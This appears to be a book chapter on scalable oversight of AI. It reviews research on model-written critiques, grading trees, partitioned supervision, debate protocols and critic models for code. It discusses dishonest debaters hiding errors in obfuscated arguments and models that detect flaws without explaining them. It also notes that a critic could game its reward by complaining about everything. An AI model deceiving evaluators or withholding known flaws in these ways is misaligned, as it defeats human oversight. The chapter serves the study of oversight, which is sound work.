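OpenAI applied splitting to a much larger evaluation task in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers by writing and running their own code. An expert would need to inspect a large body of code and results to grade one attempt, so the researchers divided each paper's grading into a tree of requirements.

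The top requirement in the tree is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. It divides into the individual contributions, then the methods and experiments each one needs, and finally criteria that a grader can pass or fail. A criterion might be that the code implements part of a model correctly, that an experiment ran, or that the results match the paper's. The researchers kept dividing until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each criterion in under 15 minutes. They weighted each requirement by importance and took weighted averages up the tree to get the final score.

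The 20 trees contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 416 per paper. Experts still needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, and would have needed over 100 for an average paper if every criterion had taken the full 15 minutes. Creating each tree took many tens of additional hours, including work with one of the paper's authors. As with the books, dividing the task made each judgement manageable but left people with far too much work.

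The labor saving came from having a model do the grading. It assessed each criterion separately, using the paper, the tree and the most relevant files from the attempt. Grading with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt, while Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. People also have to write each tree only once. At 12 hours each, experts would have needed over 7,700 hours to grade the project's 646 runs.

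To test the model grader, the researchers compared its verdicts on attempts at five papers with those of experts. It matched about 83% of the experts' verdicts, so it was a usable but less accurate substitute. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out because the final score is an average, but a grader that was consistently too lenient would raise every score. The test treated the experts' verdicts as correct, so it could not show whether using the tree made experts more accurate than grading each attempt as a whole.

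Starace and colleagues expected that more reliable graders would need less detailed trees, which would take less work to write. They found that models of the time could help people understand a paper but could not write a reliable tree on their own.

### Using experts who can only rule answers out

*PaperBench* depended on experts who understood the whole paper. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) considered questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to rule out heart disease. Their method uses what each specialist can say about one possible answer, rather than breaking up the question.

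For a question with K possible answers, the method assigns one specialist to each answer, then asks a randomly chosen specialist whether their answer is correct. A "yes" settles the question, and a "no" rules out one option. A model that chooses the ruled-out option must be wrong, but a model that avoids it may still have chosen another wrong answer.

The researchers can correct for these undetected mistakes. Each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out, so a mistaken model chooses it once in every K − 1 cases on average. If q is the share of ruled-out options that the model avoids, its estimated accuracy A is:

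A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A rejection provides less information than a correct answer, so an equally precise estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections to replace each correct answer. That number is about four in the example above, so rejections would save labor only if each took less than about a quarter of the time needed to find the correct answer. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the number is about 71. If no one can find the correct answer, rejections may be the only evidence available.

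Yin and colleagues simulated all the specialists' replies from existing answer keys and did not measure how long real ones would take. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 92.7% for GPT-5 nano, almost exactly the result from the full answer key. The typical error was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 correct answers. The method worked poorly on a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, where even 15 rejections for every correct answer left a typical error of 16 points. On most of the tests, combining rejections with correct answers gave more precise estimates than using either alone.

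Simulated specialists also never make mistakes, and the correction magnifies any mistakes that real specialists make. An error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points when questions have four options and by 15 points when they have 16. The method estimates a model's accuracy over many questions, and an evaluator usually cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer is right.

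The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggested that some open-ended work could fit this format, such as finding the cause of a software failure by asking engineers to rule out the components they maintain. A book summary seems harder to fit, because it has no short list of alternatives for specialists to eliminate.

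## Critiques that help people find flaws in summaries, 2022

A critique shows the evaluator where to look for flaws but, unlike decomposition, leaves the task whole. In tests by Saunders and colleagues on short summaries, evaluators who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. It was much harder to establish whether these evaluators also judged the summaries more accurately.

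### One model that answers and criticizes

The task was to summarize the information in a text about one topic. Evaluators wrote over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that a reader could not cover by keyword search alone. Most sets of questions also included one about a topic missing from the text, and the right answer to that question was a blank.

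In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. The story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". A question asks for the setting, and the model answers that it is a medieval kingdom. That answer became the starting point for several other tasks, and the same model learned all of them:

| Task | Minecraft example | Training examples |
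|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | A medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Decide whether the answer has flaws | Yes | 31,279 |
| Write a critique | It should mention that the setting is a video game | 15,277 |
| Decide whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes | 41,724 |
| Rewrite the answer | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft | 14,323 |

People supplied these examples, about 109,000 in total, in three rounds. First they wrote answers for the model to imitate. Once the model could answer questions, they criticized and rewrote its answers. Once it could write critiques, they marked those as helpful or unhelpful, 8 to 16 at a time.

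A critique had to be specific and deal with a single problem, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Its writer also labeled it as minor, medium, major or critical, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Most problems fell into three categories: coverage (something is missing), accuracy (something is wrong) and coherence (something is confusing or badly written).

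The model learned only by imitating these examples, without RLHF, so Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a critique that no evaluator would have come up with. They trained a single model on all the tasks so that the critic would be as capable as the model it criticized. A weaker critic might miss mistakes that the answering model could recognize, though even an equally capable critic may not describe every flaw it can detect.

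For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers converted the model's probabilities into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the helpfulness score is 0.75. The researchers could use this score to rank critiques, which was necessary because the model had to write a critique whenever they asked for one, even if the answer was perfect.

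Evaluators found the critiques helpful more often than those from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models, but much less often than those written by people. The critiques could also be repetitive. For a summary about a speech by Mike Pompeo, all five distinct critiques concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two suggested adding a letter that would not fix it. For a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family, six of the eight critiques asked for more detail about the children. An evaluator marked all six as helpful, although once one had been accepted, the others added little.

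### Three kinds of summary, with and without help

The main experiment used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words), which were longer than those in the training data. The researchers expected help to matter more on longer texts, and they noticed no drop in critique quality.

Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a person wrote an honest answer and then a misleading one with a planted flaw. The person was instructed to make the misleading answer clearly wrong but slow to recognize as such, for example by contradicting a hard-to-find detail in the passage or leaving out something easy to overlook. The person also recorded what the flaw was.

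Six evaluators who had not seen the passage worked on each question. Each received one of the three answers, with or without critiques. They were asked to write as many different critiques as they could while reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

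The model wrote eight critiques for the aided evaluators, using different amounts of randomness. A program removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which the evaluators could see. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

### More complaints and lower ratings

Aided evaluators found more flaws in all three kinds of answer. For the model's own answers, unaided evaluators found something to criticize in 54% of cases and aided evaluators in 78%. The average rating was 5.6 without aid and 4.9 with it.

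Some of the extra critiques caught real errors that people had overlooked. In one story, a man finds his coworker dead at the golf course where they both work, but an honest summary placed them at a "court". An unaided evaluator gave the summary 7 out of 7 and had no complaints. An aided evaluator adopted a critique that pointed out the golf course, and gave the summary a 5.

Most of the critiques that aided evaluators submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided evaluators found in total. If the overall total rose by half, aided evaluators must have written only about half as many critiques of their own as unaided evaluators did. The totals are consistent with two explanations. Aided evaluators may simply not have written down flaws that were already on the list, which would be harmless, or they may have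 searched less, in which case they would miss more of the flaws that the model had overlooked.

Evaluators found more major and critical flaws, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Complaints about coverage increased the most, with a smaller increase for accuracy. A critique that names a missing event gives the evaluator something specific to check. However, every summary leaves something out, so a model can almost always name an omission, and the evaluator must still decide whether it matters.

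That decision can go wrong, as it did with a question about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. An unaided evaluator gave the model's answer a 7, while an aided evaluator gave it a 5 after adopting a critique that it failed to mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department. This critique is close to a nitpick (true but unimportant), because the answer already listed the Treasury's duties. The model had given the critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17.

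### Were the extra complaints valid?

Critique counts and ratings would change in the same way if evaluators simply accepted more bad complaints. The planted flaws make it possible to test this, because the writer of each misleading answer knew what was wrong with it and checked whether evaluators had found the flaw. Aided evaluators found it 45% of the time and unaided evaluators 27%, each with a standard error of five percentage points. The 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

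Saunders and colleagues wrote that aided evaluators found the flaws 50% more often, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds. The margins of error are wide enough that either figure could be close to the truth. Both make the help sound more effective than the number of flaws still missed does. Out of 100 misleading answers, an aided evaluator would miss the flaw in 55, compared with 73 for an unaided one.

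For comparison, if two unaided evaluators each had an independent 27% chance of finding a flaw, at least one would find it 47% of the time. By this measure, eight critiques helped about as much as a second evaluator would. Real pairs would probably do somewhat worse than 47%, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

In one example, an honest summary of Azerbaijan's legal system said the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevented offenses through "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading version replaced the police service with judges. An evaluator working without model-written critiques missed this error and complained about two omissions instead. An evaluator who saw the critiques adopted one that identified the error, but did not mention either omission. Both rated the answer 5, although only one had found the planted flaw.

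The other misleading answer was about the Isle of Man Treasury. Its writer took an honest summary and deleted the final sentence, which said that the division had almost 50 responsibilities. Neither evaluator noticed that the remaining list was far from complete. The aided evaluator adopted a complaint, which the model had scored 0.04 for helpfulness, that the Treasury is not the same as its Customs and Excise Division.

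The people who wrote the misleading answers also judged whether each critique was valid. By their judgment, aided evaluators found 0.96 valid critiques per answer, compared with 0.62 for unaided evaluators. They accepted 71% of the critiques from aided evaluators and 73% from unaided ones. These similar rates are good evidence that aided evaluators did not simply accept whatever they saw, since the share of valid critiques would then have fallen.

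The same figures imply that invalid critiques also became more common. If 0.96 valid critiques per answer were 71% of the total, aided evaluators submitted about 0.39 invalid ones per answer, compared with 0.23 for unaided evaluators. Help therefore increased invalid critiques in about the same proportion as valid ones. This is a problem if each critique lowers the score of a good answer, but it might not matter to someone who wants a list of problems to investigate.

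The planted flaws cannot be used to measure how often false alarms occurred, because every misleading answer had a real flaw. That would require answers known to be sound, and the honest human answers were not guaranteed to be. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

One way to test whether help improves evaluators' overall judgement is to see whether it widens the gap between their ratings of honest and misleading answers. The paper includes ten randomly drawn examples in which aided evaluators adopted at least one critique of each kind of answer. In these examples, unaided evaluators rated the honest human answers 5.4 on average and the misleading ones 3.5. Aided evaluators rated them 4.9 and 3.2, so the gap shrank slightly, from 1.9 points to 1.7.

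However, one aided evaluator rated a misleading answer 7 out of 7 but marked its error as critical, which looks like a slip. If the evaluator meant to give it a 1, the gap with help would be 2.3 points. Ten examples are too few when a single rating can reverse the result. OpenAI released all the ratings, so others could make the same comparison for every answer.

### The time evaluators took

Earlier in the project, Saunders and colleagues had compared four critiques, eight critiques and no help. Dividing the average time by the number of critiques found gives the last column of this table:

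| Model critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Critiques found per answer | Minutes per critique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 4.8 |

Critiques hardly changed the time evaluators took per answer. Evaluators with four critiques were about 27 seconds faster, which is little more than the measurement uncertainty, and those with eight were no faster. Evaluators reported 43% more flaws with four critiques and 77% more with eight.

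Showing evaluators model-written critiques saves time if their task is to write critiques of their own. Collecting 100 critiques would take about 14 hours of unaided work or eight hours with help, though not all of them would be valid and many would be minor. If the task is instead to rate 1,000 answers, showing eight critiques with each would save almost no time.

The main experiment gave a similar result. Aided evaluators took slightly longer, apparently because they had more to write. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the number of critiques. They had excluded sessions longer than an hour, which probably included a break or a timer error.

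These times exclude the work of training the critic. At the unaided rate of 8.5 minutes each, the 15,277 critiques in the training data would have taken over 2,100 hours to write. The true figure may be lower because evaluators criticized several answers to the same passage in one sitting, but the estimate also leaves out the 41,724 judgements of helpfulness. Showing evaluators eight critiques saved about 3.7 minutes per critique found, so at these rates they would have to find about 35,000 critiques before the time saved exceeded the time spent writing the training critiques. A large project could reach that number, but for a small one it would be quicker to have people work unaided.

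The team also trained the model to support its critiques with quotations, which the evaluator's screen highlighted in the passage or the answer to make the critiques faster to check. This saved a little under a minute per answer without changing the number of critiques found. But a much simpler program, which highlighted the longest stretches of text shared by the critique and the passage, saved almost as much time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from helping evaluators find the right place in the text.

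### The comparison experiment that the team abandoned

Because RLHF usually relies on comparisons, Saunders and colleagues had first tried to test whether critiques helped people choose the better of two answers.

Critiques made comparisons faster. To measure accuracy, the researchers treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. By this standard, human-written critiques made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques produced a small improvement that was within the noise. The team stopped the experiment because detecting any effect took much more work and many more human judgements than counting critiques.

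The result with human-written critiques suggests that critiques can help evaluators make comparisons if the critiques are good enough. This also fits with evaluators considering the model's critiques much less helpful than human ones. But the direct evidence for better judgements comes from critiques written by people, and relying on those would not reduce the human work needed.

Small gains are hard to measure. If critiques raised an evaluator's rate of agreement with the panel from 75% to 78%, a study would need, by a standard calculation, about 3,000 comparisons with critiques and another 3,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The panel would also have to judge every pair of answers, adding five human judgements per pair.

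A panel of unaided people is also a poor standard for flaws that unaided people tend to miss. If each of five people has an independent 27% chance of noticing a planted flaw, at least three of them will notice it only 13% of the time. The 27% may not apply exactly, because comparing two answers is a different task from listing flaws. An evaluator who found the flaw with the help of a critique might still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the panel, and this problem grows as critics get better at finding things that people overlook.

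Counting critiques avoided these costs, but Saunders and colleagues did not test whether training a summarization model on aided judgements would improve its summaries. They suggested this as a next step.

### How far the result might extend

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes summarization as "not actually a difficult task" for people, who needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques could therefore save little time, and evaluators could have found most of the flaws themselves by reading more carefully.

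The model learned from critiques written by people from the same pool as the evaluators it later helped, so Saunders and colleagues described the method as a way of getting their evaluators to be more careful. In December 2022, Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that helping people evaluate had been easier than he expected. Possible reasons were that the evaluators "aren’t actually that careful" and that even models of limited ability are fairly good at noticing random flaws.

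If carelessness explains most of the gain, the experiment is mainly evidence about limited human attention, and weaker evidence about tasks that people cannot judge well however hard they try. A critic that only imitates human critiques may not help much with those tasks.

The results also gave less support than one might expect to the assumption behind all the 2018 proposals, that the help is easier to judge than the original task. When two evaluators compared the helpfulness of critiques, they agreed around 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about answers. Ranking critiques is partly a matter of taste, and checking whether a single critique is true is probably easier. But an evaluator also has to decide how much a flaw matters, and critiques did not make that easier.

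Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification and used to work with the OpenAI team, assessed the study in an Alignment Forum post dated June 25, 2022. He thought it was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, though the critiques seemed only "a little bit helpful". He considered the planted flaws the cleanest evidence and found the control for time less satisfying. He thought the clearest test would have measured how much critiques improved evaluators' speed and accuracy, using the verdicts of people who had read the text carefully as the standard. He understood why the team had not obtained a clear result from such a test, given the small effects and the human time required. He called the work a promising sign but not yet a convincing demonstration, which seems a fair reading of the numbers.

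OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) cited the 50% increase in flaws found as one example of progress toward recursive reward modeling, then the company's main direction for helping people evaluate models. It also warned that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

The summary experiment was unlikely to reveal such weaknesses. The same model wrote the answers and the critiques, so its critiques might miss the mistakes in its answers. People wrote the planted flaws, and a model that can detect a person's deliberate errors will not necessarily detect its own. Evaluators found more flaws in the model's answers when they had critiques, but no one knew how many flaws those answers contained.

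Harder tasks with known errors would address several of these problems, and OpenAI was already preparing a set of programming tasks that people could not evaluate reliably without help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the same basic method to code, with planted bugs in most of the training data and in the tests.

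## Whether critics can point out the flaws that models detect, 2022 to 2026

Critiques can keep helping evaluators only if critics improve about as fast as the models they criticize. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones tend to be harder to find. A critic may miss these mistakes, or it may detect that something is wrong but be unable to say what, in which case the evaluator would have to search the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of failure in 2022, and later work has made their results harder to interpret.

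### Larger models criticizing their own answers

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing capability on the summary tasks and had each criticize its own summaries. Evaluators found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in fewer than 70% of the strongest models' summaries. The flaws that remained were also harder to describe. The same critic wrote fewer helpful critiques of the stronger models' flawed summaries than of the weaker models'.

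Even so, stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed answers more often than weaker models did. Their ability to find flaws improved faster than the flaws in their answers became harder to find. This is possible because recognizing an error can be easier than avoiding it.

The researchers had no strong reason to think the trend was general. It was less clear on four artificial tasks, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques came from models trained by reinforcement learning. The training data also contained more critiques of strong models' answers than of weak models' answers, though they thought this mattered little.

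### Generator, discriminator and critique

The same model could also judge whether an answer had flaws without naming any. A model used in this way is called a discriminator. To compare this ability with critique on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each as a way of choosing between two answers, and then measured how good the chosen answers were:

- **Generator (G):** the average quality of the model's answers, with no choosing.
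- **Discriminator (D):** the quality of the answer that the discriminator rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C):** the quality of the answer that comes off better when the model criticizes both and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is.

One measure of quality is the chosen answer's win rate against an unselected answer. A perfect chooser scores 75%, because the unselected answer is in effect a random pick from the same two. Half the time the pick is the chosen answer itself, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time it is the worse answer, which loses (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%). Choosing at random gives 50%, which is also the generator's score.

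Suppose a discriminator picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and critiques lead to the better answer in 60. The discriminator's win rate is 25% plus half of 80%, or 65%. The critiques' win rate, calculated the same way, is 55%. That is five points above the generator's 50% and ten points below the discriminator's rate. A gap between discrimination and critiques suggests that the model can detect flaws that it does not explain.

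The results depended on the task:

| Task | What a critique has to name | Better way of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize part of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT: make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false | A part of the formula that is still false | Discriminator |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
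| RACE: answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critique |

On summaries, the discriminator's advantage over critiques was about the same for small and large models. People chose between answers better when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but apparently still not as well as the discriminator did.

Critiques probably did better than the discriminator on addition and RACE because they were checked. On addition, a model could guess that a digit was wrong, and a program with the correct answer would reject the guess if it was false. The discriminator's judgments were not checked this way. Being checkable is a real advantage of critiques, since human evaluators can also reject false ones.

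The gap on summaries does not prove that the model had found specific flaws and failed to mention them. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a discriminator might mark an answer down because it recognized the writing style of someone whose answers often drew complaints. People also judged the quality of the answers, and the assistance experiment had shown that they overlooked many flaws.

### A debate with a single reply

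If critiques were reliable enough, a person could judge an answer by its critique alone. One model would answer, another would criticize the answer, and the person would judge the answer good unless the critique was helpful. Saunders and colleagues called this setup two-step debate and tested a version in which the model's own helpfulness scores replaced the person's judgment. They used pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, so the correct choice was known.

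For each summary, the model wrote several critiques and kept the one it scored as most helpful. Of the two summaries, the one whose best critique scored lower counted as the honest one. Writing more critiques made the choices more accurate, but accuracy appeared to level off below the discriminator's. The researchers concluded that this simple form of debate would probably work worse than ordinary RLHF on these summaries.

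The helpfulness score may partly explain this result, because it did not separate serious flaws from nitpicks. A critique of a clumsy sentence in an honest summary could be rated very helpful. The researchers also expected debate to be more useful when people's direct judgements were consistently biased. On these summaries, people may only have made occasional careless mistakes, which a model trained on enough of their judgements can average out.

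### Bugs that a classifier missed

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison on code. They trained classifiers on a large amount of extra good and bad code to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Small classifiers did little better than guessing, while larger ones improved steadily. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

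This complicates the 2022 results, in which the discriminator seemed to serve as a measure of what a model could detect. If that measure were complete, critics should rarely have found bugs that the classifier had confidently missed. Training a discriminator is evidently an imperfect way to draw out a model's abilities, so even if critics matched a discriminator exactly, the model might still be able to detect other flaws. Saunders and colleagues had already raised one possible explanation for why critics found the missed bugs, which is that writing a critique helps a model work through the problem, as writing out the steps helps with arithmetic.

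The 54% does not show that critics were better than the classifier overall, because the cases were chosen from the classifier's failures. The classifier might look just as good on a set of bugs that the critics missed. A critic can also list several suspected problems, one of which may be the planted bug, whereas the classifier gives a single verdict. McAleese and colleagues found that classifier scores did not predict critics' performance especially well, and left the gap to future work.

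### Wrong arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Some flaws may be impossible for any critic to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater makes a long argument for a wrong answer, and both sides may know that it contains a mistake, but neither can find it.

Suppose the argument is a 100-step physics calculation with one wrong step. The honest debater has solved the problem another way and knows that the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible. Challenging a step at random gives only a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Telling the judge that there is a mistake somewhere does not help either, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct.

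The problem affects decomposition as well as critiques. Splitting a question is supposed to produce easier parts, but a dishonest debater who chooses how to split it can break an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists solving the problem of obfuscated arguments as one of the conditions for debate to work.

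In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one reply, which is to require a complete argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win without far more computing power than the opponent. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be too long for a model to write, even when the model's reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

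In the physics example, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole calculation has only a 37% chance of being right. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate was unreasonable, which it cannot do reliably without locating the mistake.

The drawback is that a correct 100-step calculation could fail in the same way. The protocol reliably accepts a true claim only if the prover can find a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, many overlapping tests could make a convincing case that a program works, even if no single test was decisive. If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

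Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, an honest prover can win, and an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with similar computing power. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The theorem applies to players who choose nearly the best available strategies. It does not establish whether training produces such players or whether important real-world claims have stable arguments.

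### Critiques of critiques

If critiques also become too hard to judge, people might judge critiques of them. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two answers and wrote what the researchers called a critique, which explained which reasoning was sound and gave the participant's own answer. At the next level, a participant read two answers and two critiques before answering.

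| Task | Direct answer | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote among critiques, similar total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy rose at each level, but participants also had more earlier work to draw on, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The largest advantage over a vote was four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and there was almost no advantage on either reading task.

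The time savings also depend on who does the earlier work. In the Chinese reading task, the final judgement took about 10 minutes, compared with 18 for a direct answer, but people had spent another 63 minutes producing the two answers and two critiques it relied on.

Wen and colleagues had two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model write answers and critiques for people to read while working on harder questions. In mathematics, people answered 44% of questions correctly on their own, 69% after reading two answers by the larger model, and 70% after also reading its critiques, so nearly all the gain came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. People usually did better than the model's output at the previous level, so their judgement added something, but the study provides little evidence that each further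 level makes the task easier.

Models gained less when they criticized their own answers and then their own critiques. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time after reading two wrong ones. These models were small by later standards, but the second result illustrates a general risk that a higher-level critic may never consider the alternative if every earlier answer contains the same mistake.

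### How often recent models name the right flaw

To find out whether critics identify real flaws, researchers need to know what the flaws are. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Most of the flawed answers came with a description of the error or its location. They tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could tell that an answer was flawed and whether they could name the error. Another model decided whether the named error matched the recorded one.

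| Flawed material | Errors named by the best model | Errors named by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery answers, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban answers, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The expert figures come from one clinician for the medical exam answers and a majority vote of three for surgery, so they are not equally demanding. The last row is the most worrying for oversight, because an evaluator who checked only the verdict would see nothing wrong. But experts often disagreed about these arguments, and some of the apparent misses may be ambiguous cases.

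Models that were good at detecting errors were not always good at naming them. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what was wrong. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 was also given a correct solution, it found the recorded error 79% of the time, so part of the difficulty seems to be working out the correct answer.

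These tests measure how many known flaws a critic finds, which is called recall. A critic could raise its recall by complaining about everything, so its precision, the share of its complaints that are good ones, matters too. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, used reinforcement learning to train a small critic of machine learning papers to balance the two. Its reward was the F1 score:

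F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A critic with 65% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 17%, while one with 50% for both has an F1 of 50%.

A complaint counted toward precision only if its premises were correct and it cast real doubt on a main claim of the paper. Recall was the share of known complaints that met this standard that the critic also made. The known complaints came from human reviews and from reviews by GPT-5.2. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had judged their quality, and its judgements agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

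On 100 papers that Ryu and colleagues had kept out of training, the results were:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic, 4 billion parameters | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 74% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 52% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 44% | 25% |

The F1 scores are averages over papers, so they cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Claude Opus 5 found by far the most known problems, but about seven in ten of its complaints were mistaken or minor. PaperCritic found fewer but would waste less of a reader's time.

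Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the reward for recall, precision rose to 65% but recall fell to 10%. Without the check that a complaint was correct, recall was 53% but precision was only 13%. Training on papers also helped with other kinds of review. On legal contracts, for example, recall rose from 15% to 37%, while precision stayed almost unchanged at about 15%.

These detection rates depend heavily on the grader. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, Claude Opus 5's recall fell from 74% to 54% and DeepSeek's from 55% to 34%, while PaperCritic's barely changed. PaperCritic still had the highest F1. The only human evidence comes from seven experts who each compared two reviews of one paper. Five of them preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's.

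Training of this kind rewards a model for describing flaws, which a discriminator never has to do. But it needs a judge that can tell correct criticisms from mistaken ones. When Ryu and colleagues used a weaker model to check correctness during training, PaperCritic's precision fell by 27 points and its recall by 18. The recall reward also gives a critic no credit for finding a flaw that no earlier reviewer described.

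## Critic models for code, 2024

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Code is harder for people to check than a short summary. Evaluators took a median of about 50 minutes to review one short program, roughly eight times as long as evaluators had spent on a summary in 2022, and they still missed serious bugs. But code has an advantage for research, because whether a reported bug is real is usually less a matter of taste than whether a summary omits something important.

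ChatGPT had written the programs in its answers to requests in its own training data. The researchers kept answers that were at least half Python and used the largest block of code in each. Unlike the 2022 critic, CriticGPT learned through RLHF, so it was not limited to imitating human-written critiques.

### A security check with two holes

One task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function works out the full path of the requested file and refuses access unless the path begins with "/safedir".

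This check looks right and would pass a casual test, but it has two flaws. The path "/safedir-private/salaries.txt" also begins with "/safedir" but leads to a different folder. Someone could also place inside "/safedir" a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another file, and have it point to a file elsewhere. The function checks where the link is and then opens the file it points to.

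CriticGPT quoted the line containing the check and commented that a similarly named folder or a link would defeat it. An evaluator who had noticed neither problem could confirm the first in a minute by creating such a folder. CriticGPT also recommended Python's commonpath function or a more robust method. Commonpath compares whole folder names, so it would fix the first problem, but the second would remain unless the program also looked up where links lead. An evaluator who confirmed the first problem and then trusted the commonpath repair would still have an insecure program.

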